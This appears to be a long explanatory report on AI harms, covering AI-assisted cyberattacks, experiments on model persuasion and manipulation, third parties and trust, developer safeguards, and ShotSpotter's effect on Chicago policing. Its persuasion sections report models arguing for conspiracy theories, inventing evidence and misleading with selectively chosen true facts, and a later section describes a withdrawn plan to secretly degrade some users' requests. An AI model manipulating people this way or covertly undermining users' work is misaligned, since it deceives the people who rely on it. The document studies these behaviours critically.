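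According to Google, such tools are fast but easy to notice for now. Many AI-written exploits also don't work, which slows attackers down but can also waste defenders' time. After patches for two flaws came out in October, hundreds of useless exploits appeared online, and security staff had to check them all.

The public record of AI-assisted attacks is growing quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online register, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023, including 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work with some autonomy in 79 of those 177 (45 per cent), compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 (16 per cent). The register counts published reports, so greater attention may explain part of the rise. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers.

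### Attack against defence

Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic expects them to benefit more than attackers in the end. Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security researchers had feared, but they are now an essential part of defence. Developers could likewise use AI to remove flaws before they release a program.

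In the short term, finding flaws is much faster than repairing them. By April 2026, after about a month of searching, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated serious. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, though this is an early figure. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before reporting them to avoid overwhelming maintainers.

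A patch also protects only those who install it. A browser may update itself overnight, but a hospital or factory may have to test a patch first and find a time to shut down its equipment. Small firms may have nobody to do the work. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly exploit known flaws that owners haven't fixed, only much faster and on a larger scale. But prompt patching alone can't stop zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before a patch exists, and Google counted 22 of them in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

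*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for the search, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. Defenders can share the cost, because a single repair can protect every user of a program. But volunteers maintain many important programs and may have no budget for such a search.

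A simple model with invented numbers shows how defenders could end up ahead after a dangerous transition. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. A defender searches it with an AI model that finds any given flaw with probability *q*, and repairs whatever turns up. An attacker then searches independently with the same model and gets in if he finds at least one remaining flaw. His chance of doing so is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))²⁰

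If the owner of a computer installs only four-fifths of the repairs, *q*(1 − *q*) becomes *q*(1 − 0.8*q*).

| Chance that the model finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in, all repairs installed | Attacker gets in, four-fifths installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 62% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 99% |

Neither attacker nor defender finds many flaws with a poor model. A middling model helps the attacker most, because he often finds a flaw that the defender missed. A very good model leaves the attacker few flaws to find, provided that the owner installs every repair. In practice, two searches with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which favours a defender who searches first.

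An owner who installs only four-fifths of the patches gets almost none of the later improvement. The model understates the danger to such owners because it assumes that attackers must find each flaw on their own. The system that Google discovered used the patches as a guide, so every patch that an owner hasn't installed may show an attacker where to look.

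## What does the evidence show about persuasion?

Persuasion is the hardest test of the claim that a model can be dangerous because it works as intended. Changing people's minds is often legitimate, so a successful argument, unlike a successful cyberattack, may have no obvious victim. Teachers, doctors, charities and election candidates all try to persuade people, and a model that does it well could talk a smoker into quitting.

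Persuasion by an AI model can do harm even if the model says nothing false. The aim may be harmful, such as talking someone out of their savings. The harm may also come from scale, since one chatbot can talk to a million voters in an afternoon, far more than any canvasser could, or from concealment, if people don't know who is trying to persuade them or why.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group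 that had no such conversation.

A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinion by 10.6 points. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

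Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies at each turn, a small open-weight model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the weaker of those GPT-4o versions. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from a determined group with a modest budget.

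Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. By these figures, false claims rise from about one per conversation to between six and seven, and true claims from about five to about fifteen.

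The falsehoods look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its source. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made its claims more accurate without making it less persuasive. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. So the most persuasive settings of 2025 would have failed a truthfulness requirement, but a developer might correct the errors and keep most of the persuasive power.

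### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models competed with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants held text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

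| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

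The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of its replies. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With limits close to the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, which supports the idea that it wins by making more claims. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the reported effect of coaching implies that they made fewer than five claims per conversation.

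In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more. The model was roughly three times as effective, but that multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers had to type and might have done better face to face.

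The approaches that change people's opinions most don't seem to be the best at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signatures, but by the least of the eight approaches. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause.

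A truthfulness requirement covers less of what a model says in such conversations, because the model may make no factual claim when it asks a sympathiser to imagine regretting inaction or to choose a time to act.

### The same skill, for and against conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known beneficial use of AI persuasion. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent among those who argued with the model, and in the first of the two main experiments about a quarter of them no longer leaned towards the theory. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. A professional fact-checker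 assessed claims the model had made and rated 99.2 per cent of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

The model in that study was accurate, persuasive and useful. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether models could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and nearly all the theories were false.

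| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction about accuracy, the model was not clearly more persuasive, on average, when it argued for the truth. The instruction reduced the model's power to promote the theories by nearly two-thirds but left most of its power to debunk them. This is the best evidence that a truthfulness requirement can reduce harm from persuasion.

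Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The model also made some false claims despite the instruction, but belief still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations.

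A fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly argued for the theory as instructed and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The models therefore differed in disposition, but not necessarily in capability.

### How true facts can mislead

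A calculation with invented numbers shows how paltering works. Suppose 100 independent facts bear on whether a new drug is safe. Forty suggest it is, and each of these multiplies the odds that it is safe by 1.2. The other 60 suggest it isn't, and each divides the odds by 1.2. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all 100 facts ends with odds of 1.2⁻²⁰, or about a 2.5 per cent chance that the drug is safe.

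A chatbot working for the manufacturer recites 20 of the favourable facts. A listener who takes them for a fair sample will put the odds that the drug is safe at 1.2²⁰ to 1, a probability of 97.5 per cent. A human salesman with time for only four of them would bring the listener to about 67 per cent. Every statement is true, so both score 100 per cent on an accuracy test that checks claims one at a time, and the test can't detect what the chatbot left out.

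Selected facts mislead people who treat them as a fair sample. A juror expects a defence lawyer to leave out awkward evidence and allows for it, but people may not do the same with a chatbot if they think it is simply answering their questions. Telling them that the chatbot is trying to persuade them should therefore make it less persuasive, and there is some evidence that it does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, in three groups where only the disclosure differed. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. Labelling a message as AI-generated may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not reduce persuasion.

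Checking for transparency, which is on both NIST's list and the European one, can therefore identify some of the harm that checking for accuracy misses, as long as the disclosure covers the system's purpose and not just the fact that a machine is involved.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws on several philosophical accounts of what separates acceptable persuasion from manipulation. One approach, which the paper associates with Daniel Susser and others, focuses on how the influence works. A rational persuader offers reasons and evidence for the other person to examine, whereas a manipulator bypasses that person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Robert Noggle's account focuses on what the manipulator produces in the other person, which he calls a "faulty mental state", such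 as a false belief or a fear far out of proportion to the danger.

Noggle's account fits the drug example easily because the listener ends up with a badly mistaken belief. The first approach fits it less easily because the listener did reason from evidence, though Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information as a method of manipulation. The volume of claims raises a similar problem, since rational persuasion is supposed to survive scrutiny and an AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes gives people little chance to scrutinise any of them. In the contests with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

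Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also tried to measure manipulation by testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India on questions of public policy, investment and health. They gave the model a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative techniques or not to deceive. A comparison group read slanted information cards instead. For the policy conversations, a second AI model searched the replies for eight warning signs, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

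At least one sign of manipulation appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. The two versions changed minds about equally often on policy questions, but the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences on health. The number of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how much people's views will change.

This test comes closer to measuring the difference than the others that Akbulut and colleagues review, most of which examine only what a model writes, sometimes to a simulated user. But, as they acknowledge, its measure of changed minds combines the effects of good and bad arguments. One of the eight signs, an appeal to fear, is sometimes justified, as when a doctor warns a patient about a lump. The signs also don't include the selective use of true facts, so a model could pass the test and still mislead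 people about the drug.

### Beyond the paid survey

Sceptics can first point out that the effects fade quickly. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to the AI or to human persuaders, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Debunking conspiracy theories is an exception, as Costello and colleagues found no significant fading after two months.

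The participants were also paid. Outside a survey, people can close the window as soon as a chatbot brings up immigration policy. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it may be hard to get people to talk for that long in ordinary life, and that a campaign's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

The closest experimental evidence on elections comes from *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in December 2025. During campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they had a model argue for one of the two leading candidates. This changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it isn't clear whether the results would hold in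 real politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations have used AI for two-way text conversations with members of the public. Like most entries for political influence operations in the incident databases, these reports show that somebody tried the technique, but not that it changed a result. None of the experiments described here recorded how anyone voted.

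A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why a decisive effect would be hard to achieve. Suppose a campaign in a country of 10 million voters gets 2 per cent of them into a long conversation with a chatbot, which changes the votes of 6 per cent of those. If a third of the changes last until polling day, 4,000 people switch sides. That moves the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. If the chatbot instead reached half the voters on the eve of the election, before the effect could fade, it would move the margin by 6 percentage points. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots could cancel much of that shift.

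Few campaigns could reach half the voters, but some AI developers might. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A slight bias might go unnoticed in any single conversation, even by someone who carefully checked its facts, and the election result would also affect voters who had never used the chatbot.

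## To whom is a trustworthy system trustworthy?

A survey of a chatbot's users leaves out everyone else the chatbot affects. The word "trustworthy" makes these people easy to forget, because those who use it rarely say who is doing the trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes a formula from the political scientist Russell Hardin, "A trusts B to do X". For example, we may trust a surgeon to operate on us but not to look after our savings. Calling an AI system trustworthy identifies B, the system, but not who trusts it or what they trust it to do.

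### Trust that serves a bad enterprise

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), uses a similar form, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. On her account, trusting people means accepting that they could harm you but not expecting them to. She starts from another philosopher's remark that whatever matters to people thrives in an atmosphere of trust, and adds that exploitation and conspiracy thrive in it too. For example, a gang planning a robbery needs a driver who will turn up on time and keep quiet. If the driver is trustworthy to the gang, the bank is less safe. Baier concludes that destroying trust can be a proper moral goal.

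Baier's account may not strictly apply to machines. She distinguishes trust, which depends on another's good will, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. If a chatbot has no good will, people can only rely on it, though they may trust the firm behind it. The formula is still useful because reliance also involves someone who relies and something they rely on the machine to do.

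Baier's test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent is whether it would survive each side learning what the other is counting on. A marriage in which the husband counts on his wife's fear fails, because she would start looking for a way out once she realised it. Two burglars who count on each other's professional pride would pass, since neither would mind the other knowing. The test leaves out the householder they rob. Baier admits this defect, writing that her test treats only two-party relationships and ignores the wider network around them.

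Hardin's theory suggests why firms might neglect people who aren't their customers. He holds that people are trustworthy when they want a relationship to continue and therefore adopt the other person's interests as part of their own. This describes a software company and its subscribers quite well, but the company has no relationship to preserve with a stranger whose photograph a subscriber uploads.

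That stranger is a third party, someone affected by a system who neither uses nor deploys it. Third parties usually haven't entrusted anything to the system, so they fit the formula badly even as A, the one who trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* mentions a similar objection from the philosopher Karen Jones, who thinks three-part analyses miss a basic form of trust that terror often undermines. A woman walking through a town square, for example, assumes that nobody is keeping a record of where she goes, without trusting any particular camera to do anything.

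### Whose expectations?

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary from which NIST takes several of its terms, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Suppose a man asks a chatbot to find the new address of a former partner who moved to get away from him. He expects a quick and correct answer, and she expects him not to find her. If only buyers and users count as stakeholders, a chatbot that gives him the address is trustworthy under this definition. If everyone affected counts, the chatbot cannot meet both his expectations and hers.

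Somebody therefore has to decide which expectations the system should meet. According to the notes to the definition, the relevant characteristics depend on the sector, the product and the technology, but the notes give no rule for resolving conflicts between stakeholders. Dacon takes the widest view, asking that trustworthy AI benefit all human beings, including future generations. That includes the woman, but it doesn't explain how to weigh her interests against those of a user with a good reason to look for someone, such as a solicitor trying to trace an heir.

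The same question arises about people. Nancy Nyquist Potter distinguishes being trustworthy within a particular relationship from being fully trustworthy, which requires a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can't just mean honouring whatever trust people place in you, since someone might trust you to hide a murder. Full trustworthiness therefore requires a judgement about which trust is legitimate.

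The words "in a verifiable way" also favour customers in practice. A firm can log its response times and ask users how satisfied they are. The woman doesn't know the search took place, so her expectation is unlikely to appear in anyone's records.

### The mulching satire

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) take the neglect of third parties to an extreme in *A Mulching Proposal*, a mock research paper about an algorithm that deals with food shortages and an ageing population by turning old people into "high-nutrient slurry". They then improve the system according to a prominent ethical framework of the time, based on fairness, accountability and transparency. They correct a demographic bias in whom it selects, explain its choices to the people selected, and give them a chance to object. The abstract describes the result as "a more ethical and beneficent system".

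The auditors consider the old people only to compare one group's chance of being mulched with another's. The system treats old people evenly and openly, but it serves other people's interests.

The satire overreaches as an argument against all lists of properties. NIST and ISO/IEC both list safety, and a machine that kills people is unsafe unless whoever defines its conditions of use leaves out the people it kills. The satire works better against the narrower idea that making a system fairer and more open is always progress. That mistake is easier to make with real systems, because few are so obviously deadly.

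### Three systems that serve their users

This question arose about face recognition soon after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate among the three was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Many readers concluded that the companies should make such software work equally well for everyone. The writer Zoé Samudzi disagreed in 2019, arguing that it was no progress to make Black people equally visible to software that the police would use against them.

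An example with invented numbers shows what each side means. Cameras scan 100,000 people at a march, 50 of whom are on a police list of activists. The old software recognises 80 per cent of those on the list and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, which gives 40 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Its replacement recognises 99 per cent and wrongly flags one in ten thousand, so it finds nearly all 50 activists and produces only about 10 false alerts. Passers-by are much safer from wrongful arrest, which happened to Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 after software wrongly matched his picture to footage of a shoplifter. The activists are worse off because the police can identify more of them. The share of alerts that are correct also rises from 29 to 83 per cent, which gives the police a good reason to use the cameras more often.

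Whether accuracy helps the person in the picture depends largely on whether that person is also the user. Someone unlocking a phone with her face wants the software to recognise her, but she may not want it to recognise her at a protest march. A fairness score would be the same in both situations because the software does the same thing.

Language models raise a similar problem with text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether models could guess personal details such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' public comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people. Even a passing comment about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work suggests Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions.

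Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts. In one setting, their method found 68 per cent of the matches with 90 per cent of its answers correct. The best older method found almost none at the same accuracy. The better such a method works, the more it endangers a blogger who writes under a false name to avoid a violent relative or a government.

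A privacy property covers some of these harms. NIST warns that AI systems can infer people's identities or private information about them. But a developer can protect its training data perfectly and still sell a model that can infer where a stranger lives from clues she published herself. Removing the model's ability to draw conclusions from scattered remarks would not be a good solution, because a model that assists a doctor needs the same ability to take a medical history.

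Sexual deepfakes are the least ambiguous of the three cases, because the same picture satisfies the user and harms the victim. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded 46 incidents of sexualisation among the 499 they studied. The "undressing" tools they could identify were built on open-source models such as Stable Diffusion. They cite earlier research which found that many of these tools don't mention the age or consent of the person in the picture.

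Transparency helps people who might otherwise believe a lie, but it does little for victims of fake nude pictures. Classmates who pass round such a picture of a girl may all know that it is fake. Li and colleagues favour tracking and detecting synthetic images, but they cite other researchers' objection that a detectable picture can still do harm. They also note that laws against spreading these pictures, such as the US Take It Down Act, leave victims with the work of getting them removed.

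### Who was harmed in 499 incidents

In the same study, Li and colleagues found that most of the generative AI incidents they examined harmed people or groups who hadn't directly and intentionally used the system. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers read and labelled the reports, recording up to two harmed parties for each incident and every problem that contributed to it.

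| Problem that contributed to the harm | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Objectionable collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Weakness against manipulative prompts | 19 | 4% |
| Failed safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

Hallucination was the most frequent problem in incidents that harmed users, as when a lawyer cites an invented case and loses her reputation. Incidents that harmed outsiders most often involved malicious or unwelcome use, such as sending a magazine so many machine-written stories that its editors stop accepting submissions. Impersonation and identity theft alone accounted for 108 incidents. Li and colleagues infer that tests of what a model can do mostly address harms to its users, and that protecting outsiders requires studying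 how people use the model.

They also argue that a normal check on dangerous products no longer works. People who choose a risky product usually bear much of its risk, so they have a reason to demand a safer one. Here, strangers bear most of the harm while users get the benefit. This argument slightly overstates the divide, because the strangers may also be users of AI. A woman depicted in a deepfake may use a chatbot at work every day. The chatbot's benefit doesn't compensate her for the harm from the deepfake, but she has some influence as a customer.

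An earlier study, by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), found the opposite. It covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, and the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative and older AI, and research on speech generators supports this explanation. However, the methods also differ, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to label the incidents. The two studies may also differ on who counts as interacting with a system. For example, a jobseeker whose application a program scores may or may not count.

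Like most incident collections, the later study over-represents deepfakes and single events, so its figures probably exaggerate the outsiders' share. Some harms that build up slowly, including isolation and loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether any harm had occurred. The study is good evidence that harm to outsiders is common and usually involves a system doing what its user wanted, but weak evidence about the exact split between users and outsiders.

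### How developers rank users and others

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) offers a way to describe such conflicts. It treats an assistant's alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. The man looking for his former partner gains at society's expense. A chatbot that steers customers toward its maker's products favours the developer over the user. The paper also counts an assistant as misaligned if it favours society over the user, for example by restricting people's freedom too much for a collective goal like national security.

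The account depends mainly on the word "disproportionately" but provides no scale for measuring it. Developers have had to make their own rankings. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three "principals" whose instructions the model should act on: Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the users. The model should generally trust them in that order. An operator can restrict what the model does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests.

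Everyone else is a non-principal. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Under the constitution, the model should also weigh possible harm to third parties, considering how likely and severe it is and how many people it would affect. Since the model usually can't check who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. For example, most people who ask for a private person's home address may want to send a card. Refusing would slightly inconvenience them, but sharing the address could get that person killed.

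OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A web page or email that the model reads while working has no authority of its own, so its author can't redirect the model by writing commands in it. Some of the fixed rules, such as the ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, protect outsiders, and neither developers nor users can lift them.

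Both documents mainly rank who may give the model orders, which isn't the same as ranking whose welfare matters. Third parties are in roughly the position of a litigant dealing with the opponent's solicitor, who mustn't lie to them but doesn't work for them or take their instructions. The documents also describe the behaviour the companies want, and a model's actual disposition may differ.

### What protecting others costs users

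Developers can protect third parties only by imposing conditions on users. The clearest recent example is Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model whose help with biology worried Anthropic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, describes what Fable 5's customers had to accept.

Customers also lost some privacy, because they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Stored records help investigators piece together a job that an attacker has split into parts, as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 did, but the records include everyone else's data too. A law firm that can't leave its clients' papers on another company's computers would have to use a different model. Retention can even work against the people it should protect, since a man's stored conversation about his former partner contains her details as well as his.

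Users also lost some availability. By thezvi's estimate, about 5 per cent of an ordinary user's requests triggered the safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and the development of rival models. As a hypothetical illustration, if one request in 100,000 is malicious and the filter always catches it, the filter interrupts about 5,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. If Anthropic reduced the trigger rate to 1 per cent, as thezvi urges, the filter would still interrupt about 1,000.

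Whether that is too many depends on what the malicious request would have led to and on how much harm an interruption does. In the chat product, an interruption did fairly little harm because a blocked request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. thezvi argues that the realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything, because Anthropic was never going to release the model without safeguards. On this view, customers who felt cheated of 5 per cent were making the wrong comparison.

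Users may also have to give up anonymity. OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using some of its models through its API. Such checks make it harder for a banned attacker to return under another name and let a company give wider access to people it has vetted. They also exclude people without an accepted document and create a store of identity data that someone could steal. The pseudonymous blogger and the man looking for his former partner both want to hide who they are, and a check that identifies him would also identify her if she used the same model.

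### The developer as censor

Many users object that a company that overrides them is a self-appointed censor. They didn't elect it and often can't see its rules, and its decisions may suit its own business. Baier illustrates the underlying complaint with a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. However kind her intentions, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents didn't entrust her with redecorating.

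When a system openly refuses a request, the user gets less than he asked for but still controls his own affairs and can go elsewhere, like the customer of a locksmith who won't open a neighbour's door. The complaint about lost control applies much better to secret interference, which Anthropic briefly planned. Anthropic announced in Fable 5's system card that when people used the model for certain work on developing advanced AI, the company would make it less effective without telling them, by altering their requests or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

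After furious protests, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, apologised, and promised to show users whenever a safeguard moved them to the older model. It described a real tradeoff between visible and hidden safeguards. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard until they learn how to avoid it, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and will interrupt more innocent people. thezvi thinks the visible version is better even if it triggers ten times as often, because a hidden one makes far more people suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd.

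Baier's test supports that conclusion. The hidden safeguard depended on users' not knowing when it was operating, and their trust collapsed once they learned of it. Baier allows that people can properly trust security officers who keep some things from them, so secrecy alone doesn't make a safeguard untrustworthy. But citizens accept that secrecy from officers whose job is to protect them. Anthropic was limiting work that might help its competitors. thezvi considers that legitimate but grants that the motive may have been partly commercial. Users could not tell how much of the restriction served public safety and how much served Anthropic.

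The censorship objection is therefore mainly about accountability, and leaving users unrestricted wouldn't answer it. The company would still be deciding what happens to third parties by letting its customers do as they like. A user whom Fable 5 interrupts can at least appeal or cancel a subscription, but the woman whose address a chatbot gave away can do neither and may have to sue. Li and colleagues conclude that developers will seldom protect such people adequately unless an outside body rewards them for it or compels them to.

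## How can a successful deployment harm society with no malicious user?

An AI system can do its job and leave people worse off even when nobody wants anything harmful. These cases include those that Hoffmann classes as integration harm. Such harms are easy to miss because each decision behind them looks sensible, such as a police force buying a gunshot detector, an employer buying better hiring software, or a student asking for help with algebra.

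### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a commercial system that uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a shot came from, a person checks the recording, and dispatchers send police there. It appeals to police forces because, by one estimate, witnesses report only about 12 per cent of gunfire. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

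Every alert takes up police time. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) count about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day in the city, taking about 75 hours of officers' time. They estimated the effect on emergency calls by comparing how response times changed in districts that had received the system and, over the same period, in districts that had not. For the most urgent calls, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find a free officer (23 per cent), and officers arrived about two minutes later (13 per cent). These calls also became 9 per cent less likely to end in an arrest. The delays were longest when few officers were on duty or alerts were frequent, which suggests that the alerts caused them.

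Topper and Ferrazares (2026), the journal version of the study, reports almost the same figures for calls unrelated to gunfire. One weakness of the 2024 draft is that about 45 per cent of arrival times were missing, though dispatch times were complete. The draft found no significant change in gun arrests or in the number of victims, but it does not argue for or against ShotSpotter. Alerts might still produce useful evidence or deter later crimes, and a force with enough officers might avoid the delays. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that Chicago would need 36 per cent more officers to avoid them.

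People disagree about whether ShotSpotter works. Its maker claims 97 per cent accuracy, but no independent test had confirmed this by 2024. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) cites research that found an extremely high rate of false alarms. If most alerts are false, the Chicago case is partly an ordinary failure of the system. But even a perfect detector would slow the response to other calls unless the city hired more police, because officers spend about 20 minutes at the scene of an alert, and a genuine one could easily take longer.

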